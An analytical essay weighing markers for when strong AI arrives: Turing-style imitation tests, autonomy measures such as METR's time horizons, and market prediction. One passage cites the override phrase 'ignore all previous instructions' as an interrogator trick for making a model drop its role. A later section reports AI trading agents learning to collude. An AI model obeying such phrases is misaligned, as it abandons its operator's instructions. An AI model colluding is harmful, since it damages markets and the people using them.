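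Imitation tests can also cover tasks other than chat. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI agents with people on six tasks, including word association, captioning images and estimating colours. The study ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. A wider set of tasks makes it harder to pass with a single trick, but a machine still passes by producing output that looks human, so one that estimated colours perfectly could fail for being too accurate.

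Another criticism is that conversation leaves out too much. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* argues that the Turing test assumes language to be the pinnacle of intelligence, and proposes an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal has to behave like a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. According to the paper, no AI system was close to passing in 2023. Strong AI in the sense used here concerns intellectual ability, so a machine would not need a beaver's skills to qualify, but the example shows that an interview leaves many abilities untested.

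### Whether harder questioning closes the gap

Defenders of conversation as a marker can answer that these are weaknesses of brief chats with untrained judges. Over two hours, an expert could test whether the machine can learn something new, defend a plan against criticism and stay consistent. To seem human, the machine would then need much more of the ability that the marker is supposed to detect. A commenter on the prediction market *AGI When?* asked for a similar test, with AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human candidates, and hours for each interview.

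There is little evidence so far that extra time alone makes much difference. Llama with its persona is the fairest comparison, because it appeared in both the five-minute and the fifteen-minute study. Its score among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but with about 150 games in each study, a drop of that size could be chance. The fifteen-minute games had nearly three times as many messages per conversation, but interrogators in that study who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Game length also had no significant effect on accuracy in New Zealand.

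The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people detect machines. Li and colleagues found that listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often. Neither study recruited specialists and trained them to detect machines, so a panel of experts might do much better than these results suggest.

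The questions interrogators ask probably matter more than the length of the test. In the five-minute games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a model abandon the role its developer has given it. Few interrogators tried this, and those who did may simply have been more skilful. These tricks help identify a machine but reveal little about its intellectual ability. If expert judges relied on them, a strong AI could fail even a long test because of a quirk that no human shares. Questions that require learning and reasoning would be more informative, at least if the machine does not have to hide how well it can answer them.

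Using AI judges would make long tests cheaper, but they are not yet good enough. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), an article on a Hungarian science site, reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models tried to tell whether hidden partners were human or AI by asking up to ten questions. The judges identified the AI in only 3 of 98 tests. They correctly recognised people in 123 of 140, mainly because they called nearly every partner human. The models dated from about mid-2025. Li and colleagues also found that nine off-the-shelf AI models were unreliable judges of recorded speech.

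By 2026, machines had passed typed tests of five and fifteen minutes with ordinary judges, provided that someone gave them a suitable character to play. None of those passes involved expert judges, an interview of an hour or more, or live speech. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed expert judges and tests lasting hours as future work. No machine had yet passed a two-hour adversarial test, which is the strongest candidate among these tests for a marker of strong AI. Live spoken conversation is a separate test, and a machine that passed it would not necessarily be more intelligent.

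Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the bet, which uses the two-hour version of the test. The 525 forecasters give a machine an 85 per cent chance of passing before 2030. The date of a pass may be a poor guide to when a machine first became able to pass, because the rules guarantee only the final session, in 2029, and Kurzweil or anyone else on the committee who wants an earlier one has to find the money for it.

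## Autonomy as the marker

Even in a two-hour interview, the judge guides the conversation by choosing the subject, deciding which answers to follow up and noticing contradictions. People also guide chatbots through practical tasks. Someone planning a conference with one decides what to ask next, keeps track of the budget, and spots that the suggested venue is closed on Sundays. The conference may go well, but the user supplied the goals, the plan and the error-checking. Proponents of autonomy as a marker want to see what the machine can do without that help.

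Autonomy here means how far a system can carry work through to an acceptable result without human help. An observer can judge it by five things:

- Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks the system completes at a stated success rate.
- Human interventions are the occasions when someone has to correct, redirect or restart the system.
- Range is the number of unrelated kinds of work the system can do.
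- Recovery is how often the system finds and repairs its own mistakes.
- Learning on the job shows in whether the system does its hundredth task in a workplace better than its first.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A thermostat runs for years without intervention but has only one task.

Some evidence suggests that autonomy differs from knowledge. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI agents, which are models with tools for acting over many steps, had more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Recovering from mistakes matters a great deal in long tasks, because an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time but never repairs a mistake will finish a 69-step task only about half the time.

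### OpenAI's charter and Suleyman's test

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on work that people already pay for, which is an advantage over tests that AI developers design. But it leaves open whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, whether physical work counts, whether a single system must do everything, and how much autonomy makes a system "highly autonomous".

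"Most" is just as unclear, because it could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If one occupation out of ten earns 60 per cent of all wages, a machine that can do the other nine can do most occupations but only 40 per cent of the work by value. Automation also changes these shares. Once a machine does a job for a few dollars, that job's share of total pay shrinks, and the remaining human work may keep most of the value. Using the wages of a fixed year would solve this, but the charter does not name one.

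According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 shift the company's emphasis from a future AGI toward the present. OpenAI expects people to keep the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing". If an owner keeps people in charge of a system that could manage without them, counting their interventions will make the system look less autonomous than it is, and the marker may miss strong AI.

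Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a more concrete test in 2023. An agent receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling goods online. People may approve some steps and sign the contracts, but the agent has to design the products, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing.

An auditor could check the result from bank records. Suleyman's short description, however, does not settle how much approval is too much, whether the million is sales or profit, or how many attempts are allowed. The number of attempts matters because of luck. A gambler who stakes $100,000 on a single fair bet at the right odds has a one in ten chance of ending up with $1 million. If ten agents each took a risk like that, the chance that at least one would succeed is

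1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Buying a large stock of a fashionable product could be nearly as risky as the bet, so a single success would be poor evidence of ability. The test could also miss strong AI, since very few competent shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten in a few months. If the agent were allowed to trade shares, the test would mostly measure market prediction.

### How METR derives a time horizon

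The most widely cited measure of autonomy covers only task length. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, and relies on expert estimates or its own quality-control tests where it has no reliable times. An agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

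METR next fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 0.8.

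A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. An agent may finish them in much less than 12 hours, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Giving an agent many small jobs doesn't lengthen its horizon, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

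Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following values from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to a tenth. If an agent had the same risk of failing in every hour of a task, the horizon would fall only to about a third, or nearly four hours. The drop is probably larger because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for a machine. METR found that, among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

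The two values for Opus 4.6 imply that k is about 0.6. On the same curve, the 99 per cent horizon would be roughly 20 seconds. This is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, an employer who could not check an agent's work would care more about a figure like this than about the 12-hour horizon.

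### Readings above 16 hours

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to locate the model's limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence about where its abilities ended.

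When a model fails few of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on how analysts fit the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier models. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

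The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 under a title that describes capabilities relevant to AI research as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took those figures from another news outlet and gives no success rate for them.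 He also notes that most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, so the figure of a working week is less certain than METR's earlier figures of a few hours.

Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for machines. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend to predict when machines will handle a month or a year of work has to assume that there is no similar irregularity among longer tasks.

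### Work that a program cannot grade

METR's tasks are well specified, and a program can score the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work, and he also considers the human comparison group too small and biased. His argument about realism relies largely on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. Real work often involves other people, limited resources and mistakes with serious consequences, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It compares its results to what a new employee could do without knowing the project, so a horizon cannot show whether a system learns on the job.

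METR's November results included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a year earlier, when it rated every model "clearly below the bar". Only a few tasks required judgement, so they give little indication of how fast this ability is growing.

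The way developers train models may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, and it works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, and warned that it might not extend to other work. A long horizon in software could therefore meet an autonomy marker even though strong AI has not started.

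### Paid and open-ended work

Freelance jobs are a harder test because a client has to accept the result. For the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including design, video and architecture work. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do, but it shows that a model's knowledge was little guarantee of acceptable work.

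Running a business tests whether an AI can recover from its mistakes, because they build up. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and took orders, but it sold some goods below cost and lost money. In Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business, early-2025 models often made a profit, but all had runs in which they forgot an order or misread a delivery date and rarely recovered. Later that year Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 over a simulated year. This exceeded the tenfold gain Suleyman asked for, but in a simulation, over a longer period and with a tiny fraction of the money.

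AI companies now also publish figures from their own research work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still did not succeed without help, so agents can run for a long time and still have limited autonomy.

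Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours. Some gap was expected because in-house experts work faster than METR's contractors, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam estimates that effect at up to tenfold, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the company's data would understate progress.

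Judgement matters most in research that has no known answer. Suppose an agent took on an unpublished research question, wrote all the code and ran all the experiments without help, but the specialists who had posed the question rejected its conclusions. An observer who looked only at task length and human interventions would still rate the agent as highly autonomous.

METR tested models on an open-ended contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 to make training 1 per cent faster, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending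 on the model. At larger budgets, human researchers got better results, which suggests that the agents ran out of productive ideas.

Models can nevertheless greatly speed up research while people direct it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Dating strong AI by its effect on research might therefore give an earlier start than dating it by autonomy.

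### Whether an occupation is a better cut-off

These measures all vary by degree, so dating the start of strong AI means choosing a cut-off. If the cut-off is an eight-hour working day, Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026 at 50 per cent success on METR's tasks. At 80 per cent success, even Claude Mythos Preview fell short, with a horizon of four hours according to Naam. On Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI, the horizon would have to double about five more times to reach eight hours. Nothing about intelligence makes one of these choices correct, so any cut-off is a convention, though it can still be useful if people agree on it beforehand.

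Proponents can reply that a whole occupation is a less arbitrary cut-off. Employers know what they expect from a competent accountant or engineer, and they set those standards before AI companies had any reason to influence them. A year in a real job also includes the confusing instructions, difficult colleagues and gradual learning that benchmarks omit.

Epoch AI has tried part of this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities, so high benchmark scores do not guarantee that a model will meet that standard. Another comparison, by OpenAI, shows progress but not full reliability. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports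 the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, which means it failed at least once on the rest.

Using an occupation as the marker still leaves some choices open. According to iXBT, agents doing research work at OpenAI succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Someone would have to decide whether an agent that needs help only with that code can do the job. The job is also changing, because by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and supervising agents is now part of a researcher's work.

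The choice of occupation matters even more. A developer could optimise for one with plenty of training data and easily checked results, much as engineers once optimised for chess. Requiring several unrelated occupations would make a false alarm less likely, but it would also give a later date, which was already the drawback of Muehlhauser's list covering 95 per cent of occupations. The reply is half right, because existing professional standards give a good reason for requiring a particular level of performance, whereas nothing comparable supports a particular number of hours, but they give no reason for choosing one occupation over another.

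Judging how much supervision a machine needs also requires a standard. An occupation helps provide one, because employers can compare the machine with a person in the same job. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. An employee who often misjudged what their employer wanted would need constant supervision, even if they could solve such problems.

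### Speech and long work in one system

A marker of autonomous spoken language requires autonomy and spoken language in the same system. No published test appears to combine the two. Software and research tasks show how long late 2026 agents can work, but those tasks do not require speech. The best recent study of natural speech found that listeners seldom mistook the systems for people. Its recordings mostly lasted under a minute, and it gave the systems no tasks to carry out.

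Some products have begun to combine speech with autonomy. Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article, also reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini can phone businesses on a user's behalf. Such a call is a short task compared with a week of engineering. Developers could also add a voice to one of the agents that can handle the longest tasks, but the voice alone would not make the agent better at them.

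The combination would be more informative in a job where the work depends on the conversations. An agent managing a building renovation by phone would have to understand that a delivery is late, rearrange the schedule, and persuade an electrician to come on Thursday instead. METR's tasks don't involve interacting with other people or agents, so even a time horizon of a working week is weak evidence that a system could do this job.

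## The argument for financial prediction as the marker

Anyone can check a price forecast against the later price, whereas conversation and autonomous work need a judge. A machine that is right more often than other traders also makes money, so companies have a reason to build one even if they don't care about general intelligence.

### A broad problem with a large prize

In *The Awakening Marketplace*, Tim Tyler asks which practical problem is most likely to produce the first machine intelligence. He considers a search company, a secret government project and the stock market, and draws attention to the market. Traders must allocate the world's financial resources, which he calls a broad problem that takes a sophisticated understanding of the world to solve well. They also compete continuously, since a trader profits by spotting opportunities others have missed. Computers can already handle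 some of the easier trading problems, so Tyler expects machines to take over from people gradually. He also expects the work to be well funded, and cites James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by trading with computers.

Tyler presents trading as a route to superintelligence and does not propose market success as a test for it. Using his argument to support such a test also requires assuming that nothing short of general intelligence could do well at so broad a problem. Hofstadter made the same assumption about chess. The assumption is more plausible for markets, because a war, a harvest or a lawsuit can move a price, whereas nothing outside the board affects a chess position. But a trader may profit from one small regularity in past prices without knowing anything about wars or harvests.

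The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was chief scientist of Aidyia, a financial prediction firm, while he chaired the Artificial General Intelligence Society, according to Brain Preservation Foundation's *Ben Goertzel*. Before Aidyia began trading, the South China Morning Post reported that its system would predict price changes from market data, news and social media in various languages, and economic and accounting figures. That range of inputs fits Tyler's description of the problem. Once trading began, the fund made all its stock trades without human intervention. "If we all die," Goertzel said in Wired's *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund*, "it would keep trading." His work shows that a prominent AGI researcher considered markets a suitable use for advanced AI, but it does not imply that he would consider a profitable fund of this kind to be strong AI.

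Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a different argument in a March 2026 post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret for Financial Market* (2026). He thinks financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". He concludes that the first lab to develop one would "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", because trading would pay better than selling access.

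"Almost by definition" slightly overstates the case. A price combines the judgement of thousands of traders, some of whom have unpublished information, so a machine could be a better analyst than any one of them and still not beat the price. If Mollick is right about secrecy, market success would also be hard to use as a marker, because the first outward sign of strong AI might be an unexplained trading profit that outsiders would struggle to distinguish from an ordinary successful fund's.

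### Prediction as the core of intelligence

The theoretical case for the marker begins with Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 published a general method for predicting the next item in a sequence. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that would print those digits and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. A 10-bit program therefore has 2^5, or 32, times the weight of a 15-bit one. The method predicts the next digit by comparing the total weight of the programs that print 0 next with the total for those that print 1, then discards the programs that got it wrong. In an abstract reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Marcus Hutter says that this formally solves the problem of sequence prediction when nobody knows what process produces the data. Hutter combined the method with a rule for choosing actions to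 define a theoretical agent called AIXI.

Human intelligence tests also use prediction. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point to Raven's matrices, in which people see a series of shapes and choose the one that continues it. The right answer is the one that follows from the simplest pattern, so the test rewards people for finding patterns and for preferring simple ones. Legg and Hutter extended this idea to a measure for any machine:

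intelligence of an agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^−K × V.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there.

Hutter used the stock market as an example in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, noting that all traders assume some computable, profitable model of the market exists. If one does, Solomonoff's predictor will converge on the market's true probabilities, and a trading scheme based on it should be profitable in the long run. Hutter later calculated an upper limit on how long the scheme would take to become profitable, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The limit grows with the mismatch between the predictor's initial probabilities and the true ones, and also depends on the range and average size of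 the profits.

This is good support for the claim that an ideal predictor would succeed in markets if any computable scheme could. The marker depends on the converse, that a machine which succeeds in markets is generally intelligent, and the theory gives no reason to believe that. A program that exploits one pattern in one market can be profitable there and useless everywhere else. Such a program would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up performance over all environments and gives complicated ones the least weight. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets 2^100 times less weight, and a realistic description of a stock market would be very long.

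The ideal predictor is also impossible to build. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approach the measure's value, which makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the formula's preference for simple hypotheses. That preference is especially risky in trading, because other traders can easily find a simple pattern too, and their trades may remove it.

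### Making the criterion exact

A machine with no skill can "predict the prices of many financial instruments". If it always predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's, it will usually be wrong by only a few per cent. If it always predicts a rise, it will be right most of the time in a rising market. The usual solution is to measure excess return, which is the profit, after costs, beyond that of a benchmark with the same risk. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* (2025) similarly defines the value a fund manager adds as the difference between the portfolio's return and a passive benchmark's.

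A usable criterion would have to settle at least six things:

- **Instruments.** A thousand American shares are many instruments but largely one kind of problem. Adding bonds, currencies and commodities would test a wider understanding of the world.
- **Horizon.** Predicting a price one second ahead depends mostly on speed and on the orders already waiting in the market. Predicting it a year ahead depends more on business and politics.
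- **Benchmark.** A fund that borrows money to buy shares will beat a share index in most good years without predicting anything, so the benchmark has to carry the same risk.
- **Costs and capital.** A strategy that works with $100,000 may fail with $1 billion, because large orders move the price against the buyer.
- **Duration.** The test has to last long enough to separate skill from luck.
- **Attempts.** A developer who runs a hundred systems and reports only the best one will nearly always have something impressive to show.

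Costs matter a great deal when the edge is small. If a machine is right 51 per cent of the time and gains or loses 1 per cent on each bet, its average gain per bet is

0.51 × 1% − 0.49 × 1% = 0.02%.

A trading cost of 0.02 per cent would remove the whole profit, although the machine would be predicting just as well as before.

A complete rule might require one system, registered in advance, to trade 500 instruments of four kinds with $100 million for five years. The system would have to beat a passive portfolio of equal risk by more than luck could plausibly explain. Each number is a convention, like an eight-hour cut-off for autonomy. Neither Tyler's essay nor Mollick's post includes such terms.

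### Grinold's rule and the wait for proof

How long the test must last depends on how small a useful edge can be. Richard Grinold answered that question in 1989 with what he called the fundamental law of active management. *Quant 4.0* (2023) gives it as

information ratio = skill × √(independent bets per year).

The information ratio is a fund's average annual excess return divided by the volatility of that excess return, which is the typical size of its swings. If the ratio is 1 and this volatility is 10 per cent, the fund beats its benchmark by an average of 10 per cent a year. Skill is the correlation between predicted and actual returns. For simple bets on whether a price will rise or fall, *The information coefficient* (2024) calculates skill as twice the proportion of correct predictions, minus one.

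A forecaster who is right 51 per cent of the time therefore has a skill of 2 × 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. With 2,500 independent bets a year, the information ratio is

0.02 × √2,500 = 0.02 × 50 = 1.

Professional investors would consider that very good. *Trading with an Edge* (Bethke and Tricker, 2019), a research note from the investment firm Graham Capital Management, likewise reports that many well-known strategies predict market moves little better than a coin toss, and that a trader needs only a small edge.

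Such an edge takes a long time to prove. Statisticians use the t-statistic, which is the average result divided by the uncertainty in that average. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, show that the Sharpe ratio, a close relative of the information ratio, equals the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of observations. With annual figures, this gives

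expected t = information ratio × √years.

A t-statistic of 2 is a common minimum for ruling out luck, since a forecaster with no skill has only about a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching it. A forecaster with an information ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it on average. In a two-week contest, the same forecaster's expected t is √(2/52), or about 0.2, so the ranking of the contestants would be mostly luck.

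| Correct predictions | Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Time until expected t is 2 | Expected t after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100 | 0.2 | 100 years | 0.04 |
| 51% | 2,500 | 1 | 4 years | 0.2 |
| 51% | 250,000 | 10 | 2 weeks | 2 |
| 55% | 2,500 | 5 | 8 weeks | 1 |
| 60% | 25 | 1 | 4 years | 0.2 |

Four years is still optimistic for a ratio of 1, because half of all forecasters with an expected t of 2 will score below 2. A forecaster with that ratio would need about eight years to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2. The test would also produce false positives, since about 23 of every thousand funds with no skill would reach a t of 2 by luck.

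The table also weakens the idea that success in markets requires a broad understanding of the world. A program that makes a thousand independent bets every trading day can pass within two weeks even if it is right only 51 per cent of the time. An analyst who makes 25 well-researched calls a year and gets 60 per cent of them right needs four years to pass. The test therefore favours making many quick bets over the deep but infrequent judgements that people associate with intelligence.

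Counting independent bets is harder than the formula suggests. *How many independent bets are there?* asks whether a portfolio of ten shares really contains ten independent bets, since separate bets can win and lose together. Suppose a machine makes ten bets a day for 250 days, and the results of bets on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. The ten bets are then worth only

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6 independent ones.

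The information ratio falls from 1 to 0.6, and the wait for a t of 2 rises from four years to eleven.

Skill does not stay constant either. *Quant 4.0* notes that a fund can make more bets by acting on weaker signals, but this may lower its skill. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends estimating the information ratio by dividing average skill by how much skill varies over time, which lowers the ratio for a forecaster who is excellent in some months and terrible in others. Grinold's rule is best treated as a guide to how many years a test would need, and most of these corrections increase that number.

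### How much is left to predict

Eugene Fama's efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information. In its weak form, past prices do not help predict future ones. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, and the strong form to private information. If the strong form were true, no machine, however intelligent, could meet the marker except by luck.

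Fama also pointed out that measuring excess return requires a model of the normal profit for the risk involved, and that model may be wrong. For example, a fund could sell insurance against a market crash and collect premiums every year. If the chance of a crash in any year is one in ten, the fund has a 0.9^4, or 66 per cent, chance of going four years without one. Its profits over those years would look like skill when measured against a benchmark that ignored crash risk.

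Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that markets cannot be perfectly efficient. Gathering information costs money, and if prices already reflected all of it, nobody would earn anything by doing so. Traders would stop gathering it, and prices would no longer reflect new information. Some profit therefore has to remain to pay for research. That makes the marker possible to meet, but it also suggests that a machine could meet it just by working cheaply. If it read company accounts no better than a human analyst but at a hundredth of the cost, it could profitably investigate small mispricings that people have to ignore.

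Philip Maymin's *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) connects market efficiency with an open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some NP problems can't be solved that quickly. Maymin argues that if they are right, markets are not even weakly efficient.

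Checking whether a trading rule would have made money is easy, since it takes one pass through the data. Finding the best rule can be much harder. If a rule decides whether to buy or stay out based on whether a price rose or fell on each of the last ten days, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible histories and therefore 2^1,024 possible rules. Maymin gives a much smaller number, which understates his own case. With a single asset, an investor can avoid testing every rule by grouping past data by ten-day history and buying after those histories that were usually followed by a rise. But when an investor has many assets and a limited budget, choosing the best set of purchases is the same as the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. No known method solves every large knapsack problem quickly. Maymin also assumes that investors examine longer histories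 as more data accumulate, so the search keeps growing.

Maymin argues the converse by describing how an efficient market could solve hard logic problems if traders could place linked orders on up to three securities, with one purchase or sale cancelling the others. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different securities. He also gives a small empirical illustration. The reported return on momentum trading (buying recent winners and selling recent losers) was −6.56 per cent for 1927–1940, 3.65 per cent for 1941–1965 and 5.10 per cent for 1965–1989, while the amount of share data grew fourteenfold. This is weak evidence for a link with computation because it covers only three periods, one of which includes the Great Depression.

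The larger problem is that a search can be hard even when there is nothing to find. If price changes were purely random, no rule would have lasting value, and the market would be efficient whether or not P equals NP. But Maymin's argument gives good reason to think that some real patterns go undiscovered because the search is too large. A machine might find them with more computing power or a better search method, but neither would make it generally intelligent.

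Maymin (2026) claims in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* that greater computing ability also helps firms to collude. Firms that agree to keep prices high have to detect cheating, which he shows is another hard computational problem in complicated markets. He cites a 2025 study in which AI trading agents learned to coordinate, which reduced market liquidity and price efficiency. AI does not change whether P equals NP, so his prediction that it will push markets towards collusion depends on how much computing power firms have. If he is right, an AI trader's excess return could come partly from coordination, and a test based on profit would count that part as prediction.

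### When rivals own the same system

A machine can lose its excess return without becoming worse at prediction. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a system correctly works out that it is worth $110. If only one fund has the system, it can buy slowly as the price rises, pay $105 on average and gain about $5 a share. If five funds have it, each tries to buy before the others, and the price jumps almost to $110 before any of them has bought much, so all five earn very little from a correct prediction.

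Something similar happens when traders share only an idea. Maymin cites research showing that market anomalies tend to weaken substantially after publication. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* warns that dozens of funds are likely to converge on the same positions if they build on the same two or three AI models and feed them the same news. Those positions can become dangerous as well as unprofitable, because the funds may all have to sell at the same time.

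Excess return is a relative measure, so this problem has no technical solution. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. For one to beat the market, another has to fall short of it. If every trader were a strong AI, the average trader would still have no excess return before costs and would trail the market after them. Legg and Hutter preferred an absolute measure of machine intelligence to an IQ-style ranking because the group that machines are ranked against keeps changing, and a market test has the same defect.

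A system can therefore meet the marker and later stop meeting it, so a dating rule would have to use the first success and ignore later failures. Even that rule may not be enough, because a system with an information ratio of 1 needs four years to establish a convincing record, and a rival might build an equally good one within months. If several companies reached strong AI at about the same time, their edge could disappear before any of them had such a record, and strong AI would arrive without the marker being met.

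### An ordinary adult as the test case
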